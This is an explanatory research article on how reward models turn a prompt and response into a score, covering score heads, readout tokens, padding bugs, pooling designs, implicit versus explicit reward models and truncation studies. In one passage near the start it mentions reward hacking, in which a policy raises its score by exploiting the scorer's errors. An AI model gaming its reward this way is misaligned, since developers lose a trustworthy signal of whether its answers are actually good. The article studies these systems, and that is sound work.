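# How reward models compute their scores: what the final token reads, and which features decide the verdict

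## How does a reward model turn a text into a score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers usually build one by retraining a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, on records of which of two answers people preferred. They then use the number in place of human judgement where asking a person each time would cost too much.

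The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the *policy* in this role, so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The labels were noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose rankings they were trained on.

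Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the policy, scores each and returns the one with the highest score (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). It needs no further training of the policy. Developers also use reward models to produce training data. In methods described by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, a reward model ranks new answers, and developers fine-tune the policy on the top-ranked ones or on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers.

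Some tasks don't need a reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning without one, because a program could check every answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that combines such checks with a reward model. RLHF comes last of its eight stages because a preference score for open-ended writing is the signal most exposed to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors. That stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

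### From text to hidden state

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the default construction as a pretrained language model with a small linear layer attached. An ordinary language model ends in an output layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and trained the network to output one number instead. The replacement layer is called the *score head*.

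One example is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with about eight billion parameters. Software splits the prompt and response into tokens and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over the available positions and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

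Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it works on rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel between layers. What an early layer adds stays available to much later layers unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. The *hidden state* is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

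A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it must not have access to that token while predicting it. A *causal mask* enforces this by limiting attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The hidden state at the tenth token therefore depends only on the first ten tokens. The last token's hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole text, so the usual design reads the score there, often at a marker that closes the sequence. Information from the start or middle of an answer can affect the score only if attention carries it to that position.

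### From hidden state to score

The score head takes the hidden state *h* at the readout token after the final layer and computes

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a vector of the same length as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a software toolkit for studying reward models around this formula. The vector *w*, or *reward direction*, fixes the one property of *h* that counts, which is how far it lies along *w*. A change in *h* at right angles to *w* leaves the score where it was.

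The hidden state is a sum, and so the score is one too. It equals *b*, plus the dot product of *w* with the token's initial vector, plus the dot product of *w* with each sublayer's output. In a 32-layer model that makes 65 terms and a constant. (A normalisation step rescales *h* just before the head; Nadaf treats it as part of the head.)

### What the training pairs leave open

The usual training data contain no scores. They contain preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To get from pairs to scores, developers use a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

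*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected))

Training adjusts the network to make −log *P* as small as possible on average. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the gap is 2 in the wrong direction, the loss is 2.13, and the pair has a large effect on the weight update.

Suppose the hidden state has just two entries. The first rises with an answer's accuracy and the second with its length. The chosen answer is accurate and long, with *h* = (2, 2). The rejected answer is less accurate and shorter, with *h* = (1, 1). If *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the chosen answer scores 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the rejected answer scores 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1. The gap is 2, so the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.88.

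Other reward directions fit this pair equally well. The table compares three of them on the training pair and on a new pair, which consists of a short accurate answer, (2, 1), and a long inaccurate one, (1, 2).

| Reward direction | Gap on the training pair | Gap on the new pair | Probability for the accurate answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): accuracy only | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1.5, 0.5): mostly accuracy | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
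| (0, 2): length only | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |

All three have the same loss in training, but the third gets the new pair badly wrong. The same problem arises with real hidden states, which have thousands of unlabeled entries. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, each computed at one token position, and not on how the network computed them. If longer answers win more often in the data, the network can lower the loss by measuring length. More varied pairs would help by separating length from accuracy, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that in practice, limited preference data is not enough to distinguish the true reward function from wrong alternatives.

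Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models vary when only their random seeds differ. For each of three tasks, and at each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs on top of each. Accuracy hardly varied on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when the models picked the best of 16 answers on the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since answers to the same prompt can be close in quality. However, models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answer markedly lower than the model that had chosen it did. The models had at most three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the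 gap did not close as model size increased.

A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on different base models using the same source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in the values they rewarded, and these differences matched ones already present in the base models.

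The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't prove that the first answer is better. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a small penalty in training to keep the average score near zero.

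### Nineteen scores and a gate

A single score doesn't show which qualities of a text produced it. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, partly to fix that. It takes the last token's hidden state as usual, but its linear layer outputs 19 numbers, each a predicted rating on one objective, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, code readability or verbosity. The training ratings come from eight datasets in which people or language models graded answers one at a time, so this stage needs no preference pairs.

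A small second network, the *gate*, combines the 19 ratings into one score. It takes as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the causal mask prevents from containing any information about the response. It outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights can therefore differ between prompts. Safety should count heavily when a request invites a dangerous answer, and much less when someone wants help with algebra. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so before combining them, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They choose the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

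They froze the layers of an existing reward model with an ordinary score head and trained only the new linear layer and the gate. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.6% to 89.0%. The new parts had extra data to learn from, but the hidden states were unchanged, so those states must have held usable information about quality that the original reward direction missed. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) similarly criticizes RLHF in general, where most systems still compress a rich hidden state into one number.

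Some designs differ more from the default. Lambert describes reward models that score every token or every step of a chain of reasoning. Generative reward models write their verdict as text.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers mostly use four techniques to find out which properties of an answer affected its score. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier or a single direction fitted to hidden states to test whether they contain certain information, such as the answer's length. ArmoRM's 19 outputs are probes, since the network beneath them stayed fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the score may not depend on it.

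*Attribution* splits the score into the terms of the sum given earlier, one for each sublayer. It doesn't change the computation, and it measures only what each sublayer adds directly to the final hidden state. An early sublayer that mainly changes what later sublayers do can therefore have a small term even if it has a large effect on the score.

*Activation patching* captures such indirect effects. The researcher runs the reward model on two texts, such as the two responses in a preference pair, replaces one component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measures how far the score moves. When Nadaf applied attribution and patching to the same components of Skywork's model and ArmoRM, the components with the largest attribution terms were generally not the ones whose replacement moved the score most. An attribution result alone is therefore weak evidence of a cause.

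A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objective, which penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary entries. The directions, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can name, such as Markdown markup (the symbols for headings, bold text and lists). The dot product of a feature with *w* is the amount the feature would add to the score per unit of activity if it appeared in the final hidden state. The reconstruction is approximate, so any split of the score into features leaves a remainder.

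### How researchers test reward models

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. It has sections for chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and a fifth section of older preference datasets that is given half weight. Where possible, the rejected answer has a checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

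*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model in the published comparison reached 84.1% overall but 66.3% on following precise instructions.

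A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how useful it will be. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy tracked results in best-of-N selection well, but that a top-scoring reward model could do poorly in RLHF if it came from a different model family than the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a generative reward model's accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a policy trained on its scores would perform.

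*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate substance from style. In one example, an open reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

Each prompt in RM-Bench has a correct and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the three that make up the *Normal* split, both answers have the same style. In the three *Easy* comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three *Hard* ones the wrong answer does. Hard tests the effect of length as well as formatting, since one of its comparisons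 sets a concise correct answer against a longer wrong one in plain text. A reward model that judged only substance would do equally well on all three splits. In 2024, one of the strongest open reward models scored 46.6% on Hard, slightly below chance.

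## At which token is the score read, and does the choice matter?

The "last token" of a response can be a full stop, a special marker that closes the text, or padding that software adds to fit several texts into one batch. Designers can also combine hidden states from many positions, or drop the score head and compute the score from token probabilities.

### The end marker

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic made an early comparison in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They put the score head on the final token of each text and trained reward models with and without an extra end-of-context token at the end. The models with the extra token did better. The token needed no special properties, and they reused the marker that normally opens a text. They report a gain on every dataset they tried in the appendix, but in the main text they say only that the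 token sometimes helps.

Askell and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why an end-of-text marker may help, which they did not test separately. First, one or two more words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "to nobody" follows "I would recommend this plan", so a signal that the text has ended is useful. Second, because of the causal mask, the hidden state at a full stop is the same whether or not more text follows. Without a marker, the network therefore has to compute a sensible score at every token where the text might stop. With one, it needs a sensible score only where the text definitely stops.

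Reading the score at the last token is still the default. vLLM, a program for running language models, does this when it automatically converts an ordinary language model into a scorer, according to its *Reward Usages* documentation.

### How software reads the wrong position

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Every summary in their training data ends with an end-of-sequence token, and the training loss uses only the score head's output at that token. Software can apply the score head at every other position too, but the results are not valid scores. Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative. These are the last five outputs for one summary, which ends "leave me alone?":

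| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the score head | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The summary's score is 0.65, read at the end marker. Software processes texts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length, so the code has to locate the end marker before the padding. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the score one token earlier. This works only if the padding token differs from the end marker, and many projects use the same token for both. The first match is then the end marker itself, so the code reads the score at the question mark before it and returns 0.24.

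Huang and colleagues give another reason not to use the same token for padding and the end marker. Training code usually ignores padding, so it would also ignore the end marker, and the policy would never learn to stop writing.

Code that reads the score at the last position of the padded row has a different bug, because for shorter texts that position holds a padding token. Padding on the left instead of the right is harmless if the code also adjusts the attention mask. In the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, switching to left padding this way changed the average score by about 0.0005.

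Chat templates cause similar errors. A template wraps each turn of a conversation in markers, and a reward model trained on such texts learns to give its score at the marker that closes the assistant's turn. If the caller leaves that marker out, the program reads the score at the last word or punctuation mark, which in the example above would again give 0.24. If the template adds a marker that opens a new turn, the program reads the score at a token that never carried one in training. In all these cases the program still returns an ordinary-looking number, so the mistake is easy to miss. The error can also differ in size between responses, which can change their ranking.

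### Reading more than one position

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that no fixed readout suits every task. A maths answer may be right or wrong because of its last line, while a dangerous passage can sit in the middle of an answer that ends with a warning. They consider three ways to turn the hidden states *h*₁ to *h*_T into one vector *z*:

- Last token: *z* = *h*_T
- Mean pooling: *z* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*_T) / *T*
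- Attention pooling: *z* = β₁*h*₁ + … + β_T*h*_T, where β_t = exp(*a* · *h*_t + *c*) / Σ_j exp(*a* · *h*_j + *c*)

In attention pooling, training sets the vector *a* and the constant *c*, and so determines how much each position counts.

AdaJudge uses all three. A small network computes a score *s* from each vector, and the final score is a weighted sum:

*r* = π_last *s*_last + π_mean *s*_mean + π_att *s*_att

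The weights π sum to 1 and vary from text to text. They work much like ArmoRM's gate, except that they depend on the response as well as the prompt. AdaJudge also adds two or three transformer layers between the base model and the readout to adapt hidden states that were built for predicting the next token.

Miao and colleagues trained all versions on the same set of roughly 40,500 human preference pairs. The table shows percent accuracy for the versions built on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. JudgeBench is a test made up of difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

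| Extra layers | Test | Last token | Mean | Attention | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | RM-Bench, overall | 67.6 | 69.4 | – | 69.8 |
| No | RM-Bench, Hard | 35.0 | 41.4 | – | 39.6 |
| No | JudgeBench | 62.3 | 64.0 | – | 62.6 |
| Yes | RM-Bench, overall | 69.2 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| Yes | RM-Bench, Hard | 37.0 | 34.8 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Yes | JudgeBench | 65.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 66.0 |

The last token does worse than the mean on all three measures without the extra layers, but better on all three with them. The mixture has a clear advantage only with the extra layers. On the plain hidden states, it barely beats the mean on RM-Bench and does worse than the mean on JudgeBench.

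With Qwen3-8B and no extra layers, last-token and mean pooling tie at 67.3% on RM-Bench overall. But the last token gets 93.1% on Easy and 34.8% on Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, against 86.0% and 43.6% for the mean. The last-token version therefore relied more on style, a spurious feature. Last-token reading doesn't seem to always have this effect, since in the Qwen3-4B versions with extra layers, the last token did slightly better than the mean on Hard. All of these models, including the full AdaJudge, score below 50% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

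The evidence for the argument about tasks is mixed. With the extra layers, the last token was better on safety (84.7% against 77.0%) and the mean was better on maths (68.0% against 65.0%), the reverse of what the argument predicts. Miao and colleagues suggest that the extra layers spread local evidence across the whole text, where averaging can capture it. They also report that AdaJudge gives the last-token score a small average weight in every domain, but the three scores can have different scales, so a small weight may not mean a small contribution.

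The study's largest gap, which is also the hardest to interpret, came with Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller base model that scored 34.4% on RM-Bench with last-token reading and 59.9% with mean pooling. Guessing would give 50%, so the last-token model ranked the worse answer higher more often than not. That looks more like a fault in that training run than a lack of information at the last token, though Miao and colleagues call the result near-random and attribute it to the difficulty of compressing a whole text into one token.

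In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the choice made little difference. Their reward model scores several responses to a question about an image or video in one pass. The input contains the prompt and all the responses, with a separator between responses. The model reads each response's score from the hidden state at its last token, just before the separator. Averaged over six benchmarks, this gave 64.8% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for mean pooling. Three ways of combining the first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%. One of the benchmarks has only 240 questions, so a single answer changes its result by 0.4 points, and the 0.2-point gap between last token and mean pooling is weak evidence that the last token is better.

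Scoring responses together made a larger difference, though not for every base model. Yang and colleagues compared it with a conventional reward model that scored each response alone. Average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another, though separate scoring was still more accurate on three of the six benchmarks with the second model. Joint scoring was also up to 3.9 times faster with four responses. However, the causal mask lets each response's hidden state draw on the responses before it but not those after it, so a response's score can depend on the earlier responses and on its position in the list. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to limit the effect of position.

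Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, avoid rereading the text altogether. Their reward model takes hidden states that the policy already computed while writing a maths solution. It collects one state at the end of each reasoning step, usually just before a line break, and passes these states through a two-layer transformer with about two million parameters. It then averages the results and applies a linear score head:

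*r* = *w* · LN((*z*₁ + … + *z*_S) / *S*) + *b*

Here *z*₁ to *z*_S are the processed states of the *S* steps, and LN is a normalisation operation. Each training pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so the score reflects correctness rather than human preference. HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text in 15 of 16 settings, but a seven-billion-parameter verifier still did better than HSRM on the harder benchmarks.

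Li and Zhu also tested a version that used only the final state. On grade-school maths problems, with eight solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 86.1% of the time, against 86.3% for the version that used every step. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. Using every step improved ranking slightly more. The chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one to the same problem rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

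Reading more positions can also make the score less accurate. Some models write long private reasoning before their answer. When Li and Zhu restricted HSRM to the answer, the chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 0.67 to 0.74 with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and from 0.67 to 0.88 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to hidden states in the reasoning, which can reflect a wrong idea that the model later drops. Averaging includes these states in the score, even though the model has corrected the idea by later positions.

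Except in the Phi-3.5-mini run, last-token reading and mean pooling differed by at most two points in overall accuracy. On Hard, however, the Qwen3 versions without extra layers scored six to nine points lower with the last token than with the mean.

### Computing the score from token probabilities

A language model can also act as a reward model without a score head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare the two kinds. An *explicit* reward model computes *w* · *h* from the hidden state after the whole response. An *implicit* one uses

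*r* = β [ln π(*y* | *x*) − ln π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained language model assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*, π_ref is the same for the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Every token of the response contributes, and there is no readout token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this score.

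Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model with the same preference pairs and the same loss, yet the implicit kind often ranks unseen responses less accurately. Huang and colleagues found this at all three of their model sizes, with four random seeds each. They suspected several causes, including that the loss applies at one token in explicit models and at every token in implicit ones.

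#### Does the implicit model fail because it must learn to write?

One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to raise the probability of writing a correct answer in order to raise its score, and writing a solution is often harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. An implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of *e*^(δ/β). Suppose δ = 0.2, β = 0.1, and the original model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. The factor is about 7.4, so the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

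They confirmed this with an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model never produced a valid route when asked for one.

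#### How one training step affects other responses

Razin and colleagues then calculate how training on one pair changes the score of a different response. They hold the hidden states fixed, so only the final layer changes.

For the explicit model the calculation is short. A training step on a pair with hidden states *h*_chosen and *h*_rejected adds η*g*(*h*_chosen − *h*_rejected) to the reward direction. Here η is the step size and *g* is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The score of any other text with hidden state *h* changes by

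η*g* *h* · (*h*_chosen − *h*_rejected)

The score rises if *h* is more closely aligned with the chosen state than with the rejected one. The words affect the score only through the hidden state, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gets a similar change in score.

The implicit model's change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term multiplies the dot product of the two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens at those positions:

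ρ = *m* − *p* − *q* + *s*

The term *m* is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The term *p* is the probability of the new response's token at the training response's position, and *q* is the probability of the training response's token at the new response's position. The last term, *s*, measures the overlap between the model's predictions at the two positions. Terms for the chosen response add to the new response's score, and terms for the rejected response subtract from it.

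ρ is positive when the tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so training on a chosen response can lower the score of another response that means the same.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" (probability 0.5), "Sure" (0.2), "No" (0.2) or "Nope" (0.1), and training prefers "Yes" to "No". One training step raises the output layer's raw value for "Yes" by 0.1, lowers the one for "No" by 0.1, and leaves those for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. After the model rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by 0.033. The score for "Sure" therefore drops even though it agrees with the chosen answer, and the step doesn't raise it relative to "Nope".

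Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. The implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens it never saw in training, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best separating direction for the training data ranks correctly. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the base model's hidden states group responses by meaning.

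#### What happens with real responses

The experiments drop both simplifications by making all layers trainable and allowing responses of any length. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and marked the first group as chosen and the second as rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%. The implicit models had reversed the ranking almost completely, as the negative coefficients allow.

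A larger test used six language models with one to eight billion parameters, trained on either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or maths solutions (RewardMATH). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
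| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The maths results fit the theory well. The implicit models were nearly perfect on new pairs from their own dataset but close to chance on maths pairs from another source, while the explicit models did well on both.

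The chat results are less clear. The explicit models lost 8.7 points on paraphrased and translated responses while the implicit ones lost only 4.4, so the explicit models' lead shrank. Razin and colleagues argue that even unseen pairs from the same dataset test this weakness, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it means the chat results don't isolate the effect of wording. The theory also doesn't explain why implicit models trained on chat did almost ten points better on maths and code, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

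Experiments also tested whether the number of positions caused the gap. Training explicit models on the hidden states of all intermediate tokens did not account for it, and neither did removing the reference term from implicit models. The main results also held for a generative design that asks a language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This design also uses token probabilities, but only for the verdict, not for the wording of the response.

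## What happens to the score when the text is cut short?

Researchers can study the effect of cutting a text short in three ways. They can train a reward model on shortened responses and test it on whole ones, train it on whole responses and shorten the text they want scored, or leave every text whole and apply the score head at a token before the end.

Cutting a text after its 50th token gives the same score as reading the full text's score at that token, because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The two scores differ only if the software adds an end marker to the shortened text.

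### Training on shortened responses

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in preference datasets to a fixed percentage of their length, kept the original labels, and trained reward models on the shortened responses. They started from Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The table below gives the reward models' percent accuracy on RewardBench. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets, and people wrote those in SHP.

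| Training data | Whole responses | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, and worked better in the RLHFlow case. The SHP results are evidence against the idea that this happens only because language models write one token after another.

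The totals don't show how much accuracy changed within each category. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. At 33%, reasoning was back at 70.6%. Nearly all of the RLHFlow gain at 50% came from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Changes this uneven look more like variation between training runs than an effect of length, so the table is weak evidence that shorter training data is better.

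Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on shortened Skywork responses. Training on whole responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training with 40% of the response kept also gave 24.9%, but with 25% kept the win rate was 21.1%, so the training no longer helped.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is concentrated in the early part of a response. Their results support only the weaker claim that the early part contains enough signal to train on. The later part could contain just as much, since a response that starts well often continues well. Training on second halves alone would help settle this. Cutting every response to the same percentage of its length also leaves the longer response longer, so a reward model can still learn to favour length. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened data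 may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) locates the signal by how common tokens are rather than by their position. After the researchers deleted the most frequent tokens from both responses, a frozen reward model still agreed with the human label on 61.4% of pairs. The deleted tokens, scored on their own, carried much less of the signal.

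### Scoring shortened texts

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted parts of the text at scoring time instead. They tested four open reward models on maths problems. Two are from Skywork, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two are built on Llama 3.1 8B. All four estimate whether a solution is correct, rather than how much people would like it. Three are process reward models, which score every step, and for those Xu and colleagues used the score at the final step.

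Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how much each score changed when they deleted part of the input. Removing the question changed scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. They plot these changes as distributions without giving average sizes, but they report numbers for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, when the reward model chose among N solutions after each change to its input.

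| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Llama, final score only, N = 8 | Llama, process model, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

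For the Skywork model, removing the question reduced the benefit of selection by 0.4 points, and removing the second half of the steps reduced it by 1.9. The full benefit was only 2.1 points because the policy already solved most of the problems. The Llama columns have more room for differences. In those columns, the model that gives only a final score lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points of benefit without the question, about as much as it lost without half of the steps, and removing the second half mattered no more than removing the first.

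A reward model can use the question even if deleting it changes the score only slightly. When the wrong question was attached, both Llama models did worse than no selection at all. Changing the numbers in a question also moved scores more than deleting the question did, especially on grade-school problems. The most likely explanation is that a worked solution repeats much of the problem, so the model can score it without the question, but scores it less reliably when the question contradicts it.

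Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. But the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish these explanations, because a solution that conflicts with its question is wrong, and a reward model that judged correctness perfectly would also score it low.

The size of a score change can also mislead, because the ranking stays the same if deleting the question lowers every solution's score equally. Such shared shifts do matter when a dataset spanning many prompts is filtered by score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses in such a dataset. They then tested subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the rankings within any prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all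 six open reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The part of the score shared by all responses to a prompt was therefore informative.

### How well do early scores predict the final one?

A reliable early score would save computation. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes a way to speed up best-of-N selection by abandoning answers that score badly partway through. Other methods use a reward model to help choose each token.

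*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens of a response and its scores for the whole response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested a different reward model on 50 prompts and found that the correlation between partial and full scores rose steadily as the partial text grew longer.

Results for preference pairs are much less encouraging. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each pair to the same number of tokens. Reward models scored the beginning of the chosen response higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. The correlation in *InCo-DPO* may look stronger partly because some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their truncated and full scores were identical. It also appears to pool different prompts. If so, any score shift shared by all responses to a prompt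 raises the correlation without helping to rank those responses.

The reward models may have judged the shortened responses correctly despite the low figures, because the opening words often don't settle which response will be better. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the shortened responses in place of humans. The two models' judgements matched the preference for the whole response in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length.

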